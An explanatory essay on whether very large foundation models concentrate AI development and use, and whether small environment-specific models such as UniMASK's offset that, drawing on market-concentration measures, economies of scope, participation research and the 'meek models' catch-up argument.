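# Do Large Foundation Models Concentrate AI Development, and Do Smaller Environment-Specific Models Offset It?

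## The question and the terms it depends on

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term. One of its examples is GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest foundation models are expensive to train, and critics argue that this expense concentrates the development and use of AI. Smaller models, which a university group or small firm can train for a particular setting with its own resources, might counter that concentration. How far they do so depends on how one defines concentration and where one looks for it.

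Carroll, Paradise and colleagues (2022), in *Uni[MASK]*, raised the issue about their own field at the end of a technical paper. They had built UniMASK, a framework for training a single model on many prediction tasks within one simulated world. Their "broader impacts" statement is a short paragraph on social consequences, of a kind that leading AI conferences had recently begun to require. In it they make three claims:

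1. Very large foundation models may become the norm for sequential problems as well as for language, and this "de-democratizes development and usage".
2. UniMASK needed much smaller models and less computing power than similar projects, which leaves open the option of modestly sized foundation models, each specific to one environment.
3. The work still encourages the trend towards large models.

The second claim is only that an option stays open, which doesn't mean anybody will take it up. Carroll and colleagues never claim that small models would cancel the effect of large ones. They also give no reason for the third claim. A likely reason is that their experiments mostly favoured broad training over narrow training, which is also an argument for larger models.

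### What the citation supports

For the first claim, Carroll and colleagues cite only Pratyusha Kalluri's 2020 essay in *Nature*, "Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power". According to a summary in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, Kalluri argues that AI systems reinforce the existing order, harm people who are already marginalised, and move control over decisions away from the people whose data they use and towards concentrated interests. In Kalluri's view, words like "fair" and "transparent" do little to stop this, and companies can use them as cover. Kalluri wants a field that "exposes and critiques systems that concentrate power" and that builds new systems together with the communities they affect. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) use the essay to define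 genuine ethical work as work that shifts power from the most to the least powerful people in society.

That is a reason to care who controls AI, but it only weakly supports the claim that large models reduce the number of people who can build or use it, because Kalluri writes about whom AI systems serve, whatever their size. Bommasani and colleagues, a group of more than a hundred authors that includes Kalluri, come closer to supporting that claim. They cite the same essay when they worry that marginalised communities will have no part in developing models that only a few organisations can afford to train.

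### A robot in a maze

A sequential decision problem is a task in which an agent acts step by step and each action affects what it faces next. For example, one of the two test beds Carroll and colleagues used simulates a robot in a four-by-four maze. The maze contains a key, and a locked door stands between the robot and its goal.

The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the robot's cell and the key's cell. It includes the key's cell because the right move in front of the door depends on whether the robot already has the key. An *action* is a move the robot can make: up, right, down or left. A *reward* is a number given after each action to score it. In this maze, a step towards the goal earns 1, a step away earns −1, and anything else earns 0. The *environment* is the maze and its rules, for example that a move into a wall leaves the robot where it was. Training aims to produce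 a good *policy*, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state.

Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models for Decision Making*, set out the standard formal version, the Markov decision process. It has six parts: the set of states, the set of actions, the reward function, the transition function (which new state follows from a state and an action), the probabilities of the possible starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ of at least 0 and less than 1. One run through the environment, with its states, actions and rewards in order, is a *trajectory* $\tau$. Its score is the return, the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

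$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $H$ is the last step. Suppose the robot has the key, stands two steps from the goal, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The direct route earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If the robot first steps away and then needs three steps back, it earns −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 1.44. Without the discount, both routes would earn 2, so the robot would gain nothing by taking the direct one.

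A robot can learn a policy by trial and error or from recorded data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its policy. This takes a lot of practice. Yang and colleagues cite a figure of seven days on a graphics processor for a single Atari game. Learning from recorded data uses a fixed set of past trajectories instead. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to give high probability to whatever an expert did in each recorded state. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded rewards, so it can aim to do better than the people or programs that produced the records. Its methods often penalise a policy for straying far from recorded behaviour, because the records contain no evidence of what would happen there.

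The difference matters for concentration because it changes what a newcomer lacks. Trial and error requires computing power and either a simulator or a robot that developers can risk crashing. Learning from records requires the records, which whoever runs the robots or game servers already has. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point about foundation models in general, that organisations already collecting data on a large scale start with an advantage and have reason to protect it. A small model makes trial and error easier for a newcomer but does much less to help them get records.

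Yang and colleagues explain that traditional offline learning uses data from the task at hand, whereas the foundation-model approach first trains on diverse data, such as text and images from the internet, and then adapts the model to the task. But data from different environments are hard to combine. Two robots may have different bodies, sensors and possible movements, so it is hard to use recordings of both cutting an apple to train a third.

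Carroll and colleagues' phrase "environment-specific foundation models" is slightly odd, because Bommasani and colleagues define a foundation model by its broad data, and records from one maze are narrow data. The breadth is in the tasks, since one model can imitate an expert in the maze, head for a chosen goal, or reconstruct how the robot got where it is. "Environment-specific model" is the safer name because it covers any model for a single environment, however many tasks it handles.

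### Four meanings of democratisation

"De-democratises" is a vague charge until someone says what was democratic before. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that companies and commentators use "democratisation" for at least four different things:

- *Use*: more people can use AI systems. Lower prices and simpler interfaces help here.
- *Development*: more people can take part in designing and building AI. Sharing models is one way to achieve this, and so are grants of computing time, training courses and organised volunteer projects.
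- *Profits*: the money that AI earns reaches more people, through taxation, for example, or through a binding promise by AI firms to give away part of any enormous profits.
- *Governance*: more people have a say in decisions about whether, how and by whom AI is built, used and shared.

Carroll and colleagues name only development and use. A foundation model can be widely used even when few people are able to develop one. Bommasani and colleagues report that Google's search engine had four billion users in 2021 and relied partly on BERT, a foundation model for language. Search was free, and BERT was about as widely used as any technology. That same year, the vast majority of AI researchers could not train foundation models because of the computing cost and the difficult engineering. Google had released BERT's trained parameters, so outsiders could study and adapt the model. But most could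 not train a rival with a different design, which Bommasani and colleagues suspected might be necessary to fix the faults of such models. "Development" therefore has degrees, from adapting someone else's model to training one's own from the beginning.

Low prices do not rule out concentration, even in development, because users of cheap computing still depend on its suppliers. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that deep learning's need for computing centralises power even where computing is cheap, and draws a comparison with golden rice, a genetically engineered crop.

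An open project can also build a large model and widen participation in AI development. Seger and colleagues describe BLOOM, a large language model that works in 46 languages. More than a thousand volunteers developed it over about a year, with coordination from the start-up Hugging Face and money from the French government. A small model may not need such outside funding.

The four aims can also conflict. If the public had a real say and preferred to restrict access to a dangerous system, more democratic governance would make development less democratic. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI tools for drug discovery, which few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain from having and which someone could use to find new poisons. A small set of authorised users could run the tools while everybody gets the medicines. For this reason, Seger and colleagues treat governance as the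 basic sense of "democratisation" and would prefer the plainer phrase "broad accessibility" for much of the rest. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, go further and argue that democratising AI effectively requires governing it democratically, with public processes for decisions that affect whole societies.

Small environment-specific models most directly affect development. They affect use only if people have a reason to use them. They could make governance better or worse, because a thousand independent developers are harder for one company to control but also harder for a public body to supervise.

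### Layers and measures

Concentration is the degree to which a few organisations hold most of something, so the answer depends on what is measured. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of suppliers and customers in which four layers matter most for this question. Chip designers and manufacturers such as Nvidia and TSMC are furthest upstream. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft buy the chips and rent out computing power. Developers such as OpenAI and Mistral train models, often on rented machines, and application builders turn the models into products. One organisation can be in several layers, as Google is when it both rents out computing power and trains models.

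A small model affects some of these layers more than others. Carroll and colleagues trained their models on one shared server with eight Nvidia graphics processors. A university group can train models on equipment like that, but doing so does not change the chip layer.

Two measures are common. The five-firm share adds up the market shares of the five largest firms. It is easy to read but blind to how those five divide the market among themselves. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) squares every firm's percentage share and adds up the squares:

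$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so two markets with the same five-firm share can have very different index values. For example, the top five firms might together hold 90% of a market, with ten tiny firms holding 1% each. The index is 1,630 if the top five hold 18% each, but 5,010 if one of them holds 70% and the other four hold 5% each.

The index runs from nearly 0 to 10,000, the value for a market with a single firm. As Akimitsu (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence*, dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value. United States agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, which corresponds to between five and six equal-sized firms. Akimitsu calculated the index for many layers of the AI industry, and the table below shows five of the results with their equal-firm equivalents.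 Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given time. The last three rows divide the chip layer into the fast memory that AI processors need, the step that joins processor and memory in one unit, and the machines that print the finest circuits.

| What is measured | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud platforms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
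| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1 |

These figures show modest concentration near the user and severe concentration near the factory. Akimitsu concludes that public debate about AI competition has focused on the least concentrated part of the industry. That conclusion is fair but limited, because the first row measures only use. Customers spread their use over about a dozen providers, but the row doesn't show how many other organisations could train a comparable model. Carroll and colleagues worry about concentration in both use and the ability to train models.

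Akimitsu acknowledges that the index has limits. High concentration is not the same as market power, because a firm may have won its share by being better. The result also depends on how one defines the market. Akimitsu cites research finding that American product markets grew more concentrated nationally between 1990 and 2014 while local concentration fell. AI that makes decisions has the same problem, because "all models that control robots" and "models that control robots in one company's warehouse" are different markets with different leaders. Instead of using market shares, Cen and colleagues map about 9,700 documented relationships between organisations from public sources. Their map is good for tracing who depends on whom, but it leaves out private deals, and its coverage is densest around the large model developers from which the search began.

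### What would count as an offset

Small models offset concentration if, at a stated layer and on a stated measure, it is lower than it would have been without them. Concentration does not have to fall over time for this to be true, because small models might only slow its rise. A fall is also not enough to show an offset, because a second large company entering the market might have caused it.

Three values of the measure make the idea exact. Let $C_0$ be concentration had large models never become the norm, $C_L$ concentration with large models and no small ones, and $C_S$ concentration with both. If large models do concentrate the layer, so that $C_L$ is greater than $C_0$, the share of the increase that small models undo is

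$$m = \frac{C_L - C_S}{C_L - C_0}$$

An $m$ of 1 or more is a full offset, a value between 0 and 1 is partial mitigation, and 0 means that the small models made no difference. We can observe only $C_S$. The other two quantities describe scenarios that did not happen, so any estimate of $m$ has to be rough and indirect.

The answer can depend on the choice of measure. Suppose that $C_0$ is an HHI of 1,000 and that two companies with five large models each then divide a field equally, which raises the index to a $C_L$ of 5,000. A hundred university groups then train one small model each and together attract 2% of all use. Measured by use, the index falls to about 4,800, so the small models offset about 5% of the increase. Measured by the number of models each organisation has trained, it falls to about 124, far below $C_0$, so they more than offset the increase. Both calculations are correct,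 because many groups can build models while nearly everyone still relies on two companies.

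## The case that large foundation models concentrate AI

People who think that large models concentrate AI usually reason in four steps:

1. A model's capability rises with its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training it.
2. Developers pay for training before they sell anything, and the bill is the same whether they end up with ten customers or ten million.
3. One general model can do many tasks, so its developer can spread that bill over more customers than a specialist could ever reach.
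4. Those customers' payments and usage data go into the next, larger model.

If all four steps hold, the leaders pull further ahead with each generation and fewer organisations can afford to follow. Bommasani and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2021, writing of the "fundamental centralizing nature" of foundation models. They expected the barrier to entry to keep rising until even agile start-ups would struggle to compete, a trend they also saw in search engines. They added that whoever owns the data and models also gains decision-making power, leaving people who don't own them with less income and fewer opportunities. But they did not think this was inevitable, because the outcome also depends on the choices of policymakers, managers and workers.

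### Capability and training compute

GPT-3 is the standard example of improvement through scale. According to Bommasani and colleagues, it was partly an experiment in scale, and OpenAI achieved large gains with a larger model, more data and longer training, without major new ideas about design. Researchers have also fitted *scaling laws*, formulas that predict how performance improves as training compute grows. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic study of the market for foundation models, points out that these laws reduce companies' uncertainty when they invest. A company is more willing to pay for a huge training run if it knows roughly what it will get.

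Bommasani and colleagues concluded that researchers need large models even to ask the right questions about some abilities, because those abilities had appeared only in models above a certain size. One example is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from examples in its input. They considered small models good enough for studying effects that change gradually with scale.

Training also needs data, and developers are running out of high-quality public text. In a talk covered by Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025), Korinek mentioned concerns about this "data wall" and three possible ways round it: synthetic data, more efficient training algorithms, and using more compute outside training. Synthetic data and extra compute outside training both replace scarce text with computing power, so they favour developers with the most compute. More efficient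 algorithms could help smaller developers too, but only if someone publishes them. Korinek and Vipra report that most labs shared their findings on model design fairly freely until ChatGPT's release in 2022, and that competition has since made them more secretive.

The first step is therefore fairly well supported for general capability, even if each further gain takes more compute than the last. It is less well supported for a single task, because some tasks have a best possible result. No policy for the four-by-four maze can beat the shortest route, so a larger model cannot improve on a small one that has found that route.

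### A bill that comes before any sale

Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into three parts. Pre-training, which creates the general model, is a large fixed cost. The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra, for example, cost an estimated 130 million dollars in 2023. Fine-tuning, or further training for a narrower purpose, adds a much smaller fixed cost for each area of application. Running the finished model costs relatively little per use. Each additional customer therefore lowers the average cost.

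A high fixed cost keeps out only organisations that cannot raise the money. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the top three models on a popular leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra take this as evidence that the frontier is open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts".

Bommasani and colleagues' forecast about start-ups was only half right, because newcomers did reach the frontier, but with the backing of people and companies that were already very rich. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the four top-ranked labs in November 2024, had begun as start-ups. Microsoft and Nvidia had invested in OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had invested in Anthropic, and Musk had backed xAI.

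Newcomers also face obstacles that early developers avoided. Early developers collected text from the web before many sites objected. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites had since blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs. Newcomers also often have to offer higher pay to hire people away from the market leaders. Universities lose out in this competition for researchers too, as the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022. This also hurts small models, because university groups are among those who would build them.

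### One model for many tasks

The third step depends on what economists call economies of scope: it can be cheaper for one producer to make many products than for many producers to make one each. An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that training a general model costs $F$ = 500 million dollars and that adapting it costs another $a$ = 10,000 dollars per task. A specialist model costs $s$ = 110,000 dollars per task, and both kinds of model do every task equally well. Covering $n$ tasks then costs

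$$C_{\text{general}} = F + an \qquad \text{or} \qquad C_{\text{specialist}} = sn$$

The two totals are equal when

$$n^* = \frac{F}{s-a} = \frac{500{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000} = 5{,}000$$

| Number of tasks | General model: total (dollars) | General model: per task (dollars) | Specialist models: total (dollars) | Specialist models: per task (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500.01 million | 500.01 million | 110,000 | 110,000 |
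| 1,000 | 510 million | 510,000 | 110 million | 110,000 |
| 5,000 | 550 million | 110,000 | 550 million | 110,000 |
| 20,000 | 700 million | 35,000 | 2.2 billion | 110,000 |

Now suppose the whole market is 20,000 tasks. One supplier of a general model can serve it for 700 million dollars. If two suppliers each train a general model and take half the tasks, they spend 600 million each, or 1.2 billion together. Economists call a market a *natural monopoly* when one firm can serve it more cheaply than several could. The single supplier could charge 50,000 dollars per task and make a profit of 300 million. A rival with half the market would spend an average of 60,000 dollars per task, so it would lose money at that price.

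The number of suppliers that can survive depends on the training cost and the size of the market. Nobody will pay more than 110,000 dollars for something they could build themselves for that amount. At that price a supplier needs 5,000 tasks to break even, so a market of 20,000 tasks has room for at most four suppliers of equal size. If the training cost rises to 2 billion dollars, a supplier needs all 20,000 tasks and there is room for only one. If the market then grows to 80,000 tasks, there is room for four again. Korinek and Vipra describe the same opposing effects in the real market. Rising training costs push it towards natural monopoly and growing demand pushes it away, and in 2024 they thought it unclear whether costs or demand would grow faster.

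A buyer with only one task can build a specialist model for 110,000 dollars, however large the market for general models becomes. It will rarely want to, though, because a supplier that has already trained a general model can serve one more buyer for 10,000 dollars and can easily charge less than the specialist model would cost. As *Foundation models in brief* (2022) notes, a company might rely on a provider's proprietary model instead of training its own. The option to build still protects the buyer, since a supplier that charged more than 110,000 dollars would lose the sale. But this protection lasts only as long as somebody has the skills and data to build specialist models.

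The argument is weakest where adapting the general model is expensive. If adaptation in this example costs 100,000 dollars per task instead of 10,000, the break-even point rises from 5,000 tasks to 50,000. If it costs as much as building a specialist, the general model never becomes cheaper. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, goes further and denies that large language models are "general purpose" in any meaningful way. Rehak writes that people can apply them in every sector because the models always produce some response. This objection is weak for office work, where the same model can copyedit a text and check computer code, but stronger for robots, because data from one robot are hard to reuse for another.

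Running costs can also change which model is cheaper. Suppose each decision by the general model costs one cent more than a decision by the specialist. After 10 million decisions, the extra cost is 100,000 dollars, which cancels the saving from not building a specialist. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would reach that total in under twelve days, while an office that requests a few hundred documents a week would take centuries.

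### Does the lead feed itself?

To judge the fourth step, Korinek and Vipra compare foundation models with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many of those markets began with one pioneer, then attracted a rush of competitors that lost money for years. Most eventually gave up, and one or a few survivors earned monopoly profits. Economists call this *tipping*. Economies of scale, economies of scope and users' reluctance to switch all contributed to it. Platforms also had network effects, meaning that a service becomes more valuable as more people join, and data feedback loops, in which usage data improves the service, which attracts more users.

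Foundation models have economies of scale and users who are reluctant to switch, but their network effects are much weaker, because someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when a stranger signs up. They also have a data feedback loop, though Korinek and Vipra say user data is not the main source of improvement. Korinek and Vipra also cite the economist Joshua Gans's result that the loop can favour a firm that is behind if the benefit of extra data falls off quickly enough. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers could license their models on the condition that data from every adapted version flows back to them, which might strengthen the loop.

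A lab with better AI can also use it to develop the next model faster, a feedback loop that platforms lack. Google reported in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and by late 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading labs. Korinek and Vipra argue that this loop could let a leading lab pull further and further ahead, unless progress becomes harder too quickly. They suggest that rules requiring labs to share research results, or to give outsiders quick access to their best tools, could weaken the effect.

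Yet the market became more competitive soon after economists first made this case. The first version of Korinek and Vipra's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) predicted a highly concentrated market with few players, at a time when OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 labs had produced models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and the revised paper describes "fierce competition". On a leaderboard where people chose the better of two responses, the top model's expected win rate against the fourth-ranked one was only 57.7%. OpenAI had also cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months.

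Korinek and Vipra compare this to *Bertrand competition*, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer. These low prices benefit buyers, but they do not refute the natural-monopoly argument. In the worked example, rivals that undercut one another down to 10,000 dollars per task would recover none of the 500 million dollars each spent on training. When prices barely cover running costs, investors have to cover the loss and pay for the next model, which makes the fourth step as originally stated doubtful. It also makes developers more likely to be forced out of the market if investors lose patience.

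Buyers can switch providers, but they did so slowly at first. At the end of 2023, products based on OpenAI's models, including Microsoft's, took 69% of spending on generative AI. That share alone would give an HHI above 4,700. A year later, several rivals had models nearly as good, yet OpenAI still led significantly in users and revenue. Akimitsu's HHI of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models suggests that customers have since spread out a great deal across providers, although spending and use are different measures.

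In the opinion column *Will AI Become an Airline?*, Brinkman (2026) asks whether AI companies will keep most of the value they create, as search and social media companies did, or pass it on to customers, as airlines do. Brinkman leans towards the airline outcome. That would be good for users but would not necessarily let more people build models. A few airlines carry most passengers in the United States, and thin profits do not make it easy to start another.

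### Ties between suppliers and developers

A market can also concentrate when companies in different layers merge or form close ties. By late 2024 Microsoft had invested nearly 14 billion dollars in OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider, while also developing competing models. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI. OpenAI asked its investors not to fund its rivals. In March 2024 Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection AI 650 million dollars for a licence and hired its co-founders and most of its staff, much like a takeover in effect. Such ties can also benefit customers, because a company that makes both the chips and the model adds one profit margin instead of two.

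Competition authorities noticed these deals early. In July 2024 the American, British and EU authorities issued a joint statement about concentrated control of inputs, the extension of existing market power into AI, and partnerships that might reduce competition. But Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact cannot keep pace with technology markets. One reason, according to Korinek and Vipra, is that business secrets may already have changed hands by the time a court undoes a merger.

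Governments could therefore set rules that apply in advance. One option is to treat providers of the largest models like electricity companies and forbid them from discriminating unfairly between customers. OpenAI, for example, gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put their competitors at a disadvantage. Fair-access rules would protect people who use someone else's model. Governments could also require companies to share training data, which would do more to help people who want to train their own models but may conflict with privacy law.

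### Open models and the participatory ceiling

In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue that releasing a model's trained parameters, which lets anyone download and run it, is not enough to end its developer's control. They reviewed how developers and researchers had sought public input and placed each method on a scale. At the lowest level, developers only consult people about their preferences. At higher levels, they discuss specific choices with them, then design the system with them. At the highest level, the people affected own the whole process.

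Most of the methods gave participants limited control. In one project, Anthropic invited a representative sample of 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a language model, and kept only the principles that most people agreed on. Participants had little say in whether to build the model, what other data to train it on, or how to deploy it.

Suresh and colleagues call this limit the *participatory ceiling*. They blame it partly on incentives, since companies answer to shareholders and gain little by giving up control. They also blame the generality of the models, because people contribute most when they know the setting, and a foundation model is supposed to work in every setting. A teacher can judge the risks of a tutoring program in their own classroom, but would find it much harder to say whether a model should in general care more about "being respectful" or "conveying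 clear intentions".

Openness doesn't remove either cause. Whether a company, a university or volunteers develop the model, somebody at the centre decides what goes into it, and anyone who wants to change it has to go through them. Suresh and colleagues add that only a few institutions have the resources to deploy a foundation model.

This argument is convincing for the original model but too strong for copies of it. Someone who has downloaded a model can usually fine-tune it without asking the developer. The developer still controls the next version and the licence. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, excluded companies with 700 million or more monthly users. The fine-tuned copy also inherits the original's biases, as Suresh and colleagues point out.

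Suresh and colleagues propose adding a layer, which they call a "subfloor", between the general model and its uses. For example, patient organisations could pool recordings of different accents and dialects to fine-tune a shared speech-recognition model. Each hospital would then decide with its patients whether to use it. The researchers concede that a subfloor with a very broad remit could centralise power again.

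An environment-specific model avoids the problem of generality because its setting is known from the start, but it does not solve the problem of incentives. If a warehouse company trains a model for its own robots, the people working beside those robots may have no more say over it than over a model from OpenAI.

### Would a bust or a slowdown help the largest firms?

In 2026 the debate turned to two hypothetical events, a collapse in AI investment and a deliberate slowdown in AI development. Some commentators expect that either would strengthen the largest firms.

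Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, many American railroads went bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined them into a few large systems. Something similar could happen in AI because Google and Microsoft have large profits from other businesses, while independent labs depend much more on investors. Zuckerman, in *AI's railroad to corruption*, fears that concentrating so much power in the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, could bring back the tainted democracy of the late nineteenth-century Gilded Age, when railroad companies had great influence over American politics.

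One reply is that a bust would also make it cheaper to start again, because bankrupt companies would sell their chips and engineers would look for work. After the dot-com crash, a glut of fibre-optic cable made it cheap to send data, which helped the next generation of internet companies. People could also keep using any open-weight model they had downloaded, even if its developer closed.

The hyperscalers might lose the most in a crash, since they have spent the most on data centres, but that depends on whether governments let them bear their losses. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, Sherer argues that the boom looks increasingly like a speculative bubble and urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse bailouts. A bailout limited to the largest firms would protect them while their smaller competitors failed, which is close to the outcome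 Wheeler fears.

The argument about a slowdown is less straightforward. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' concern that slowing down the biggest companies could entrench the leading labs while many rivals are trying to catch up. This is plausible because labs that agree to stop together no longer have to pay for the next model but can keep selling the current one. Any safety rules in the agreement would also add a fixed cost, which a company with many customers can bear more easily.

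However, a pause by the leaders alone gives everyone else time to catch up, so the effect depends on whom the rules cover. A ban on training anything more capable than today's best models would let followers close the gap, while a ban on all new large models would preserve the present ranking. People who want a slowdown for safety reasons might accept some concentration in exchange, much as Seger and colleagues accept that more democratic governance can mean less open development.

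Small models would probably fall outside a rule based on training compute because they use so little of it. A university group could keep training a model for one robot or one simulated world while the largest developers waited. Such a slowdown could concentrate frontier development further while making small specialised models more attractive, since buyers would have less reason to wait for a better general model.

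## The case that the largest models' lead erodes

The argument that large models concentrate AI development assumes that a developer who keeps spending more stays usefully ahead. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this advantage is temporary. Each extra unit of computing power improves a model less than the last, so they expect models trained or run on small budgets, which they call "meek", to approach the performance of the best ones. These meek models are general language models, so the argument applies to small environment-specific models only by analogy.

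### A fixed budget against a growing one

The paper measures performance by *loss*. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Gundlach and colleagues take their formula from earlier research on scaling:

$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

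Here $C$ is training compute in FLOP. No amount of compute can remove the 1.7, because nobody can predict perfectly what a person will write next. The other term shrinks as compute grows, but halving it takes almost 90 times as much compute.

Now suppose two developers each start with 1,000 dollars, enough for about $10^{20}$ FLOP. One spends 1,000 dollars on every new model for ever, while the other, the leader, raises its budget each year. The paper uses three yearly growth factors:

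- Better algorithms make compute go 2.8 times as far. Both developers benefit.
- Better hardware gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar. Both benefit from this too.
- The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57. Gundlach and colleagues get this number by dividing the fivefold yearly growth in training compute between 2010 and 2022 by the 1.4 for hardware.

*Effective compute* treats better algorithms as if they were extra compute. It grows 3.92-fold a year for the developer with the fixed budget and 14-fold for the leader. The floor cancels out when we subtract one loss from the other, and the gap after $t$ years is approximately

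$$\Delta L(t) = 0.85\,(0.809^t - 0.664^t)$$

Both developers start 0.85 above the floor. The leader approaches the floor faster, which opens a gap. The gap then narrows because the leader has little left to gain while the other developer is still improving.

| Years | Leader's budget (dollars) | Fixed budget: loss above floor | Leader: loss above floor | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1.0 |
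| 1 | 3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 | 1.2 |
| 3.34 | 70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 |

The gap peaks after

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\alpha \ln g_i}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(g_h g_a g_i)}{\ln(g_h g_a)}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the exponent 0.155 and $g_a$, $g_h$ and $g_i$ are the growth factors for algorithms, hardware and investment. This gives 3.34 years and a gap of about 0.20. At that point the leader's model gives the correct next token a probability of 14.7% on (geometric) average, against 12.0% for the cheap model. By year ten the figures are 18.0% and 16.5%, and a model at the floor would reach 18.3%.

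The formula for $t^*$ does not include the starting budget, so the budget affects how large the gap gets but not how long it takes to peak. That time is measured from when the budget in question was the most anyone spent. For 1,000 dollars, the paper dates this to 2017, so the gap should have peaked around 2020 or 2021, and late 2026 is close to year ten.

The exponent matters much more. With 0.057, from an older scaling study, the formula gives a peak after 9.1 years, which the paper rounds to about ten. Murray's MIT Sloan article, *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, reports a peak after roughly five years, which neither exponent produces. Newer growth rates make almost no difference. *Trends in AI* (2026), a data dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that training compute grows fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold,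 which still puts the peak at 3.3 years.

The leader's spending cannot keep growing at this rate for long, because by year twenty its budget would be about 114 trillion dollars, roughly the world economy's yearly output. But a slowdown would only help the small developer, and Gundlach and colleagues found that even a complete halt after five years changed the gap little.

### Running a model on a fixed budget

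Most people just want to run a good model, not train one. The paper calculates separately for them that the effective size of the model a user can run at a fixed price of one cent per million tokens grows ninefold a year. That matches the slowest rate in a study by Epoch AI, which found that the price of reaching a given performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test.

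Training a model nine times larger takes 81 times as much compute, because developers train larger models on proportionally more data. With the 2.8-fold annual gain from better algorithms included, the effective compute behind the user's model grows about 227-fold a year, against 14-fold for the leader's. A user who can at first afford only a model a tenth of the leader's size would catch up in about 20 months. After that, the user can't gain any further on the leader, because no better model exists.

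This calculation applies to customers, but someone still has to train the large model. The paper suggests that the cheap model might be a smaller one trained on the large model's outputs.

The paper's data also show a difference between models at a fixed price and models of a fixed size. Gundlach and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Models priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens had closed much of their gap to the best model at any price. For models of a fixed size, the gap looked constant or even growing, though the evidence was inconclusive. That does not refute the forecast. A model with seven billion parameters was still among the best in 2023, so its gap should not peak until about 2027. But the training calculation did not predict that the largest gap in the data would come in 2023 and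 2024.

Model size is also a poor measure of training budget. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, so a model of a given size now costs much more to train. Nobody has tested the paper's main claim directly by tracking what a fixed training budget buys from year to year.

### When a small gap in loss is a large gap in ability

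In the last two columns of the table, the gap falls by more than half from the peak to year ten, but the ratio between the two developers' losses above the floor rises from 1.9 to 7.2.

The ratio of two models' error rates matters for long tasks. Suppose a task has $n$ steps and a model gets each one wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which falls to one half at about $n = 0.69/\varepsilon$. A model with an error rate of 1% has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. A model with an error rate of 0.1% has the same chance on a task of 693 steps, which is ten times as long, although the two error rates differ by less than one percentage point.

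Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), who include all three people who wrote *Meek Models*, use this reasoning in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* to revise the earlier conclusion. They argue that error rates are roughly proportional to loss above the floor. If so, the leader in the table can complete tasks about twice as long as the small developer's model can when the gap in loss peaks, and about seven times as long in year ten, when that gap has nearly closed.

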